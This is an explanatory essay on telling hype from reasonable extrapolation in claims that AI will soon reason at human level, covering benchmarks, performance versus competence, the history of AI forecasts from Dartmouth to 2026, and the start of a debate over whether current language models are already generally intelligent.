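# Telling hype from reasonable extrapolation in claims that AI will soon reason at human level

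## What a claim of human-level reasoning contains

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking, such as translating a letter, planning a route or proving a theorem. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers and companies have repeatedly announced that machines reason as people do, or soon will. In September 2026 the American company OpenAI released a model named Astra and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as broadly capable as a person, may have arrived or be imminent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

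An announcement that AI will soon reason at human level is hard to assess as a whole because it usually makes several claims in one sentence. Separating them requires a few technical terms.

### Language models and benchmarks

Most current claims concern large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers first train the network on a vast quantity of text, adjusting the weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a stretch of text, the trained network returns a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Developers then train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, and on human ratings of its output. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions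 about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than simply placing a filter on top of them.

The product people use combines a model with standing instructions, stored data and often tools such as a search engine, all of which can greatly affect performance. One of Lin's examples is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Evaluators call the software around a model during a test the harness.

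A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Researchers found in 2022 that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt contained worked examples, or just a request to think step by step, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Writing out steps helps partly because each token the model writes allows another pass through the network, which can draw on the text so far. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that a model of the usual design cannot solve many multi-step problems in a single pass. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, partly on problems with checkable answers, to write such steps without prompting. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. Researchers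 still dispute whether the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer, so the name "reasoning model" describes how a model was trained and doesn't settle whether it reasons.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the practice to the late 1980s, when years of disappointed expectations had led DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded much of the field, to want a way to tell whether anything had improved. They list four components of a benchmark: a problem (such as naming the digit in a small image of handwriting), data split into training and evaluation sets, a formula for scoring answers, and a public ranking.

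### Five claims in one sentence

This invented sentence contains five claims: "The model scored 95% on a reasoning test, so it reasons like a person, so it will do a scientist's work within two years."

1. A result: the model answered 95% of the questions on this test correctly.
2. An ability: it did so because it can reason.
3. A likeness: it reasons as a person does.
4. A breadth: the ability extends from test questions to the varied tasks of a scientist.
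5. A date: a system will do that work within two years.

The result is the only part anyone has observed, and others need more details to check even that. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out what an evaluation consists of, including the system's version, its tools and computing budget, the metric, and the baseline for comparison. The invented sentence includes almost none of this. In particular, it omits people's score on the same test, and nobody can call 95% human-level without it.

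The modest step from these questions to further questions of the same kind also rests on conditions. Write $f$ for the model, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $n$ test questions with their correct answers, and $\ell$ for a rule that gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The measured error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

whereas the quantity of interest is the expected error, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, the average over all the questions that the same source could have produced. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient for treating the measured error as an estimate of the expected one: the test questions are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one source, and there are enough of them. If the invented test had 200 questions and met the first two conditions, chance alone would leave the long-run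 success rate anywhere between roughly 91% and 97%. If the questions had leaked into the training data, a fault that researchers call contamination, the score might reflect little more than memory.

### From a score to an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a given occasion, from competence, its underlying capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965, and Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that any comparison of people with machines should respect it. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate it with one student who passes by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

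A model can be in the cheat's position without anyone being dishonest. A program that stored a giant table of sums would answer every sum in the table correctly but could not add. Real cases are harder to spot, because several descriptions of an ability can fit the same score. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, considers a model that succeeds on a set of legal questions. The model may be capable of legal reasoning in general, it may be able to answer legal questions only when someone supplies the relevant text, or it may recognise patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every answer on the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding current authority. Another thousand similar questions might not show which description is right, but deliberately changing the questions could. Jo and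 Wilson (2025), in *Position*, accordingly treat a benchmark score as evidence for an inference that already presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in this sceptical direction, although low scores can also mislead. In one study they discuss, people outperformed language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

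Poor test conditions could be used to excuse any failure, so that explanation needs its own evidence. Firestone takes two cases from psychology. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but clumsy hands might explain that. Psychologists therefore showed them puppet shows, which require no motor control, and the infants stared longer at objects that floated without support. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might explain that. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Removing the suspected obstacle revealed an ability in the infants, and it made it more credible that the chimpanzee lacked one. An evaluator can test a machine in much the same way, by keeping the task, removing the suspected obstacle,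 and checking whether the score changes.

### Three meanings of "reasons like a human"

Even if a model's ability looks real after evaluation, "it reasons like a person" could mean that the model gets the same answers as people, that it gets them by the same kind of process, or that its reasoning is as general and reliable as a person's, whatever the process.

A system can match human results without reasoning the way people do or adapting as well as they do. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, found its moves by searching enormous numbers of positions, which no person does. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) also observes that Deep Blue could not adapt to a small change in the rules, which a good human player can do.

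Some of the current disagreement over language models seems to be about which of these meanings people have in mind. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind a celebrated geometry proof "is reasoning like a human would", adding that people do not use proof-checking software when they reason. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants "the right answer for the right reason", because users could then trust a system in areas where answers are hard to verify. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google wants a system to apply a procedure reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Bubeck and Mitchell may disagree less than they appear to, since Bubeck also said he is more interested in what the models can do than in why they can do it.

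Each meaning of "human-level reasoning" needs different evidence. Evaluators can compare a model's scores and errors with those of people on the same questions to help show whether it gives the same answers. To learn whether it reaches them by the same process, they need experiments that interfere with its intermediate steps or examine the network's internal workings. Testing generality and reliability requires many kinds of task and repeated attempts at each.

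A machine can be competent at a task without doing it the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network with a general method for addition would be competent at addition even if no person adds that way. The primatologist Frans de Waal gave the name anthropodenial to the error of denying such competence merely because the method is strange. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it alongside the more familiar error of anthropomorphism, which is reading human tendencies into a model's output too easily. The process still matters for predicting what a machine will do, because somebody who believes that it reasons as people do will expect it to fail where people fail, and may be badly surprised.

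The vocabulary makes it easy to slide from one meaning to another. Brooks uses the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words such as "learn" and "reason", which cover many different activities in people and usually only a small part of them in a machine. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott similarly complained that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to prove. He suggested naming it "G0034" instead and then trying to convince someone that it understands.

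### From a test to a job, and from today to a date

People often infer broad ability from a single performance, and with other people they are usually right. Brooks gives the example of a stranger who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee. The stranger can surely also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 produced the same caption but could answer neither question. Today's language models answer both easily, but a machine can still have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. Musser separates level of ability from generality for a related reason. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. A score of 95% on one test is therefore almost no evidence of breadth. That evidence has to come from tasks as varied as a scientist's,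 which range from choosing a question worth asking to noticing that an instrument is faulty.

Predicting when AI will reason at human level requires an estimate of how fast it is improving, which a single score cannot provide. The forecaster needs comparable measurements of successive systems and some reason to expect the trend to continue. They also have to say what an AI must do to qualify, since a phrase like "a scientist's work" might mean drafting papers or running a laboratory.

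It is tempting to gather decent evidence for each of the five claims separately and then assert the whole sentence. Reynolds explains why this can fail. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are two inferences, and $Warr$ means that an inference has sufficient support for its intended use, then

$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Even if each inference is well supported, the sequence may not be, because $C_2$ may not start where $C_1$ ends. For example, a benchmark may show how a bare model answers legal questions, and a law firm may show that its lawyers write sound memos when they use a product built on that model and check its output. Both findings can be correct, but the second does not follow from the first, because the system, the tasks and the human checking all differ. Reynolds also cites a case in which the missing link did harm. Vendors advertised legal research tools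 as free of hallucinations (false or invented content) because of how the tools were built, but Magesh and colleagues later tested such tools and measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Doubt accumulates even when each inference follows from the one before. If each of the four steps beyond the result had an 80% chance of holding, given the steps before it, the whole claim would have about a 41% chance of holding. Some steps can be skipped, though. A laboratory that tested a system directly on its own chemists' work could support a claim about breadth without settling whether the system thinks like a chemist.

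### Hype and extrapolation

Hype is a claim stated more strongly than its evidence allows. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) instead adopts Placani's definition, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that words like "think" and "reason" help produce the misperception. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) emphasises promises about the future, and grants that hype sometimes leads to breakthroughs. Comparing a claim with its evidence doesn't require guessing the speaker's motives. It also applies to sceptics, such as someone who watches a model fail one test and declares that no machine will ever do original science.

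To extrapolate is to project from measured results to cases or dates that nobody has yet measured, using stated assumptions. Whether an extrapolation is reasonable depends on what the forecaster knew at the time, so a single later outcome does not settle the question.

Suppose a company founder watches a program answer three customer letters well and announces that within a year it will handle all of the firm's correspondence. Three letters are too little evidence for that prediction, so it is hype, even if an unrelated laboratory releases a far better model ten months later, the founder buys access to it, and the prediction comes true.

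A research group tests successive programs every six months on the same unpublished chemistry problems. The share solved rises from 20% to 70% in five even steps, so the group projects 80% for the next test, provided that developers keep finding new training data at the same pace. Developers run out of new data, and the next program solves 71%. The projection failed, but it was reasonable, and the group can see what went wrong because it stated its assumption.

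Brooks gives an example of a trend that fit an exponential curve closely and then stopped. For about $400, a buyer could get an iPod music player with 10 gigabytes of storage in 2003, then 20, 40, 80 and finally 160 in 2007. Brooks used to show this doubling to research sponsors and extend it a few years. Had it continued to 2017, the same money would have bought 160,000 gigabytes. The largest iPhone that year had 256 and sold for more. The doubling stopped once the device could hold any reasonable person's music collection. Gordon Moore had only four data points in 1965 when he projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling for ten more years. The growth lasted about fifty, though the doubling time lengthened. The difference between the two cases was whether the cause of the growth persisted, and a forecaster can't judge that from how closely a curve fits past data.

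The invented sentence about the scientist could be rewritten as an extrapolation, though it would be less exciting: "In three yearly tests, successive models completed 20%, 35% and 50% of a fixed sample of tasks from working chemists; if the gains continue at that rate, a model will complete about 80% in two years." A critic could then ask whether the sample represents a chemist's work and why the gains should continue. The new sentence leaves out likeness to human thought because the forecast does not depend on it.

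## Past predictions and their outcomes

To judge an old forecast by what its author knew at the time, a reader needs its exact words, the results it was based on, its deadline and its outcome. Popular histories often get the words wrong. In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many famous predictions about AI to their original texts. He found real over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but also that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known examples.

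### The founders, 1955–1970

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which called for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College studying how machines might use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. The four proposers wrote that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer, though people sometimes repeat that they expected to solve the whole problem in that time. They had little to demonstrate, and they admitted that nobody had precisely formulated their idea for handling language or worked out any examples.

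Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with a working program, the Logic Theorist, while everyone else had only ideas, the AI historian Pamela McCorduck recalled on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. Fifty years later, John McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) call the workshop's proposal wildly inaccurate, but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. Their description seems fair to the proposal's ambition but rather harsh on its actual prediction, which was only that an advance could be made.

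Newell and Simon themselves did set deadlines. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a speech that Simon had given in November 1957 at a banquet of operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve the running of organisations. The blog Conversable Economist reprints its predictions. Within ten years,

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
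2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon described the programs that had persuaded him. The Logic Theorist proved theorems in elementary logic. Another program learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that a competent judge found interesting. Simon also warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

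All four predictions missed their date. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years late. The theorem prediction is harder to date because it depends on what counts as important and how much help is allowed. The first clear case probably came in 1996, when a program at Argonne National Laboratory settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from the 1930s. The music prediction has no agreed test, although in 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach. Psychologists did come to describe the mind as processing information, but most of their theories never became programs.

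The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, summarised his complaint as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" predictions, and answered each charge. Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect. The record on the other two charges is mixed, because Simon had told his listeners how limited the evidence was but still predicted a world champion. To support a forecast that chess programs would go from the rudiments of the game to the world title in ten years, he needed a measured rate of improvement, and he gave none.

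Simon's most quoted prediction was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser found it in a 1960 essay. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a machine with human-level intelligence, because the next sentence lists jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's account of how people and machines would divide work holds up remarkably well.

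The context helps Simon less than it seems to. Comparative advantage depends on relative ability, so people could keep it in some jobs even if machines were better at every job. Similarly, a manager who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to the secretary if her lead in managing is larger. Simon's economic forecast was sensible, but his technical forecast, which he introduced with the word "technologically", was still wrong in 1980 and in 1985.

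Marvin Minsky of MIT said cautiously in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. He pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them, solved abstract mathematical problems and dealt with ordinary language. Thirty years later, a computer could beat the world chess champion, but computers still could not follow a children's story.

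The most extreme quotation attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) wrote that Minsky had promised a machine "with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this wishful and asked for fifteen years. According to Muehlhauser, two historians report that Minsky denied the quotation as soon as it appeared, and one of them adds that he wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser also cites an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser was still asking for a copy of the rebuttal in 2016, so the evidence for the denial comes from later accounts.

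The rest of the article gives reason to believe Minsky. Darrach describes watching the robot Shakey roll down a corridor at the Stanford Research Institute, search four rooms, find a ramp, push it against a platform and drive up to knock off a block. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had been changing computers during the visit and had demonstrated nothing. Photographs from October 1969 do show Shakey doing the ramp task, so Darrach may have described a real experiment as if he had seen it himself. He also misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The 1967 sentence, which Minsky did write, is better evidence of what he expected.

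### The funding cuts

In 1966 an advisory committee reported that there was no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect", and the American government cancelled its funding for translation research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. An officer of SIGART, the American computing profession's interest group for AI, told members that such criticism was an excellent opportunity to examine the field, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons".

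DARPA also reduced its AI funding at about this time. A new law required it to favour research with a military purpose, so the cuts did not only reflect its judgement of AI. Historians disagree about how severe this first "AI winter" was. Nils Nilsson, who had helped to lead the Shakey project, called the years from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

The boom came from expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists to a narrow task. One that configured computer orders saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser argues that the enthusiasm of those years was mostly about such products and hardly at all about human-level machines. Even so, older researchers warned at a 1984 panel that inflated expectations could end in disaster, and the phrase "AI winter" comes from that panel. Patrick Winston of MIT had explained in 1982 how such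 expectations grew, saying that when money was short, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." A second contraction followed at the end of the decade.

### Radiologists, self-driving cars and code

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers, had by then sharply reduced errors in classifying photographs, and reading medical scans looked like a similar task.

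Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This narrower claim has some support, since programs have matched specialists at finding particular abnormalities in controlled studies. But the advice to stop training radiologists depended on programs doing the whole job, which also includes deciding which scan to order, comparing it with the patient's history, talking to other doctors and taking responsibility for the result.

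Elon Musk kept renewing his predictions about self-driving cars. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. Tesla published a video of a car driving with nobody steering and stated in a caption that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A Tesla engineer later testified that the company had mapped the video's route in advance and that drivers had taken over during practice runs. The coast-to-coast drive did not happen. In April 2019 Musk said, "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road." Tesla opened a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

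By then Tesla's rival Waymo had been selling rides in cars with no one at the wheel for almost five years, starting in a limited area of Phoenix that it had mapped in detail. So people who concluded from Tesla's missed dates that driverless taxis were impossible were also wrong.

The industry has long postponed its predicted dates. In *The AI Illusion*, Pieraccini (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues in speech recognition promised natural conversation with machines in "a few years", every year, for decades. He cites a list of public predictions Bill Gates made between 1997 and 2005, which put the mainstream use of speech recognition at 2002, 2003, 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2015. The industry eventually kept these promises with what Pieraccini calls a completely different technology. Repeated missed dates are good evidence against a forecaster's method of choosing dates, but much weaker evidence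 about whether the technology will ever work.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made a much shorter-term forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Language models were already writing a good deal of code for programmers who checked it. By September 2025, there was no sign that AI was writing 90% of code across the software industry. Anthropic later reported that, by its own count, its model wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026.

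Amodei's 90% forecast missed its date, then came fairly close at one company, which uses its own product unusually heavily. It is hard to say whether the forecast was ever close elsewhere because Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. He also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and how the parts should fit together. Many people who repeated the 90% figure left that out and took the figure as a forecast about programmers' jobs.

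### Sceptics who were wrong

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the best-known early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program and that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Two years later, an MIT program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess.

Dreyfus protested that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not ruled out better ones. His wording invited the confusion because, as Muehlhauser notes, he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. But one of his arguments also applied to later programs. He thought that good chess players see at once which part of the board matters, and that a machine searching through possible moves cannot make up for lacking that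 sense because the possibilities multiply too fast. Deep Blue made up for much of that lack by examining around 200 million positions a second.

Dreyfus did well on the larger question. Muehlhauser expected to find him badly misinformed, but concluded that his criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues also rate him highly. They find him more reliable than the Dartmouth experts, even though he was an outsider and they had practical experience. They consider this awkward for anyone who judges forecasts by credentials.

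Sceptics next pointed to the Chinese board game Go. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for judging who is ahead. In March 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a leading professional, but only with a head start of four stones. *Wired* asked Coulom when a program would win without one, and he answered "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional on equal terms in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

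Coulom knew the field as well as anybody, and ten years was a reasonable estimate given how fast programs like his were improving. AlphaGo departed from that trend because DeepMind combined the existing search method with neural networks that evaluated positions and suggested moves. The rate of progress with one method is little help in predicting when someone will find another.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said on a podcast that no model could learn from text alone that an object sitting on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it. LeCun argued that everyone knows this, so no one writes it down, and even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering that the object would move.

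One correct answer is limited evidence, because a sceptic's example can enter the training data once it becomes famous. But models also handle new variations, which memory of the podcast would not explain. LeCun's general view that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world could still be right even though his example failed, but these results weaken his premise that facts nobody states cannot be learned from text. A model can apparently learn many such facts from how people describe other things.

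The mathematician Terence Tao gave a cautious estimate that also proved too long. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. The best models solved under 2% of them. Tao looked at some of the hardest and said they would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". Epoch added a still harder tier in July 2025. In September 2026, less than two years after FrontierMath's release, it declared that tier saturated, meaning no longer hard enough to distinguish the best systems from one another.

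Tao's remark was only about problems with a definite answer that a program can check. He misjudged how fast AI would improve at them, but he did not claim that machines could never do mathematics. In this he resembles Coulom more than LeCun, who said "never". A high score on such problems does not establish that machines can do everything a mathematician does.

### Diagnoses of the failures

The oldest explanation of the optimists' mistakes is the first-step fallacy. A 1982 *Fortune* article, quoted by Muehlhauser, defined it as the assumption that anyone who gets a simple system to work has taken the first step towards a practical, intelligent machine. Dreyfus credited the idea to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

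In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer translating more than sixty Russian sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, said that useful machine translation might be a reality in three to five years. In 1966 a committee report ended funding for the research. The demonstration had avoided the hard part, that most words have several meanings. Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", where a reader knows that a toy box will not fit inside a writing pen and so takes "pen" to mean a child's playpen.

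Early problem-solving programs ran into a mathematical version of the same trouble, the combinatorial explosion. If a program has $b$ options at each step and must plan $d$ steps ahead, trying everything means examining

$$N = b^d$$

sequences. With 30 options, three steps give 27,000 sequences, which a computer of the 1960s could manage. Ten steps give about 590 trillion. A program that solves three-step puzzles is therefore nowhere near a third of the way to ten-step puzzles, and more of the same work will not get it there.

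Bar-Hillel's own prediction shows the risk of invoking the first-step fallacy too freely. He thought a program would need an encyclopaedia's worth of knowledge to translate "The box was in the pen", and he dismissed the idea of supplying it as "utterly chimerical". Current language models translate the sentence correctly. He had identified the obstacle that stopped the research of his day but wrongly assumed it was permanent. In 2019 a critic could likewise have dismissed GPT-2, which wrote fluent paragraphs but could do little else, as an early success that would lead no further. Larger models built on similar lines later wrote working software.

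In the 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", labels such as "UNDERSTAND" that credit a program with the ability its author hopes it has. His best example was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program whose name had caused "a lot of needless excitement". He proposed calling it the Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher. In *Life*, Darrach used similar labels for the robot Shakey. He divided its programs into sensation, reason, language, memory and ego, and told readers that these matched basic human faculties. The "language" faculty handled about 100 words of written English, and the "ego" started and stopped the other programs.

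In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. He argued that seeing and walking feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is so recent that people find it hard and do it badly. If he is right, people who judge how hard a task is for a computer by how hard it feels to them will get the order wrong. The makers of the robot Shakey, for example, could write a program that planned a route, but according to one historian the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

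Simon had noticed part of this in 1960. Langlois quotes his list of what people would go on doing best, which includes using their senses and hands flexibly and walking on rough ground. But the paradox describes which tasks were easy or hard with the methods of a certain period, and programs have since become very good at recognising faces and speech. Someone who relied on it in 2015 would have predicted progress in household robots well, but not progress in recognising photographs.

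Melanie Mitchell drew these threads together in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She listed four fallacies:

- Narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Commentators made this assumption when they hailed Deep Blue as a first step towards a wider revolution in AI.
- Easy things are easy and hard things are hard. People called Go one of the most challenging tasks for a machine because it is hard for people, though a game of charades would have been far harder for AlphaGo's designers.
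- Wishful mnemonics tell us what a program does. When a system beat the human score on a dataset of "reading comprehension" questions, headlines announced that machines could read better than people.
- Intelligence is all in the brain. Several forecasters have calculated when computers would match the brain's processing power and taken that as the date for human-level AI, leaving out the body and the senses.

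The first three errors Mitchell lists restate the older diagnoses. The fourth is more a position in an ongoing dispute than an error everyone would recognise. Language models have no bodies, yet they have done many things that supporters of Mitchell's view did not expect.

Brooks's list of seven errors, published in 2017, also covers factors outside the laboratory. Besides confusing performance with competence, relying on suitcase words and trusting exponential curves, he warns against four others. The first is expecting too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. His example is GPS, which launched its first satellite in 1978, was nearly cancelled several times, and now provides navigation on ordinary phones. The second is treating future AI as magic with no identifiable limits, so that claims about it cannot be refuted. The third is imagining, as films do, that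 one astonishing machine arrives in an otherwise unchanged world. The fourth is assuming that people will adopt a working system as soon as it exists.

That last error accounts for much of what happened in radiology. A hospital that buys a scan-reading program needs regulatory approval for it, a way to connect it to existing equipment, and a decision about who is liable when it misses a tumour. None of this depends on how accurate the program is. The same error does not explain why Simon's chess prediction and Minsky's one-generation prediction were wrong, because no working system existed to adopt.

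These diagnoses show how a bad argument can look like a good one, and they help readers find the unsupported step in a new claim. But readers can't use them to predict when AI will reason at human level. A forecaster may commit the first-step fallacy and still be right because somebody else finds the missing method in time.

### Why a list of quotations gives no error rate

A count of famous failures is poor evidence that predictions about AI are nearly always wrong, because the predictions we remember are those that failed strikingly or came from famous people. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no opinion about when human-level machines would arrive, and he suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

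Some researchers were more cautious about AI, though hardly anyone quotes them. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future, if we ever have to cross" that bridge. At a discussion in 1961, he had called it almost certain that new components would shrink computer circuits dramatically within a decade, which they did. At the same discussion, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Of 67 computer scientists who answered a survey in 1972, 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, while 42% thought they were more than fifty years away.

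A little arithmetic shows how far selection can distort the picture. Let $e$ be the true share of forecasts that fail, and suppose that people remember a failure $k$ times as readily as a success. The share of failures among the remembered forecasts is then

$$\frac{ke}{ke + (1 - e)}$$

If one forecast in five fails and failures are ten times as likely to be remembered, about 71% of the remembered forecasts will be failures. Enthusiasts now also collect sceptics' mistakes, such as LeCun's prediction about the table, and could make scepticism look as unreliable as optimism without misquoting anyone.

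Even a complete collection of predictions would need scoring rules. The predictions about Simon's theorem, Amodei's 90% and Hinton's radiologists could each count as a near miss or a plain failure, depending on how one reads them. McCarthy avoided the problem in the 1970s by telling a reporter that AI would take "five to 500 years", a range that few outcomes could contradict. To calculate an error rate, someone would have to collect forecasts before their outcomes are known, define success in advance, and then score every forecast, including the unremarkable ones.

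## Arguments from definitions and from limits in principle

Some serious thinkers argue that AI has already reached human level, and others that language models never can. If either group is right, there is no need to forecast human-level AI. Both argue mostly from the meaning of words or from mathematics, without new measurements.

### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics whose fields run from philosophy to computer science. They wrote that "by reasonable standards" current large language models are already generally intelligent. Together, the University of California's account of the essay, by Erika Johnson, and the long quotations in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* give an argument with five premises:

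1. Individual people have general intelligence, although none of them knows everything or can do every mental task.
2. General intelligence therefore means strong performance in many domains. It does not require perfection, a human-like mechanism or superhuman ability.
3. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines the same way.
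4. Current models converse convincingly, reach gold-medal standard at olympiads and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields.
5. General intelligence does not require the abilities that current models lack.

The evidence for the fourth premise includes the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. Another San Diego group reported in 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real people for human. Chen and colleagues do not claim that models make revolutionary scientific discoveries, and they point out that hardly any people do either.

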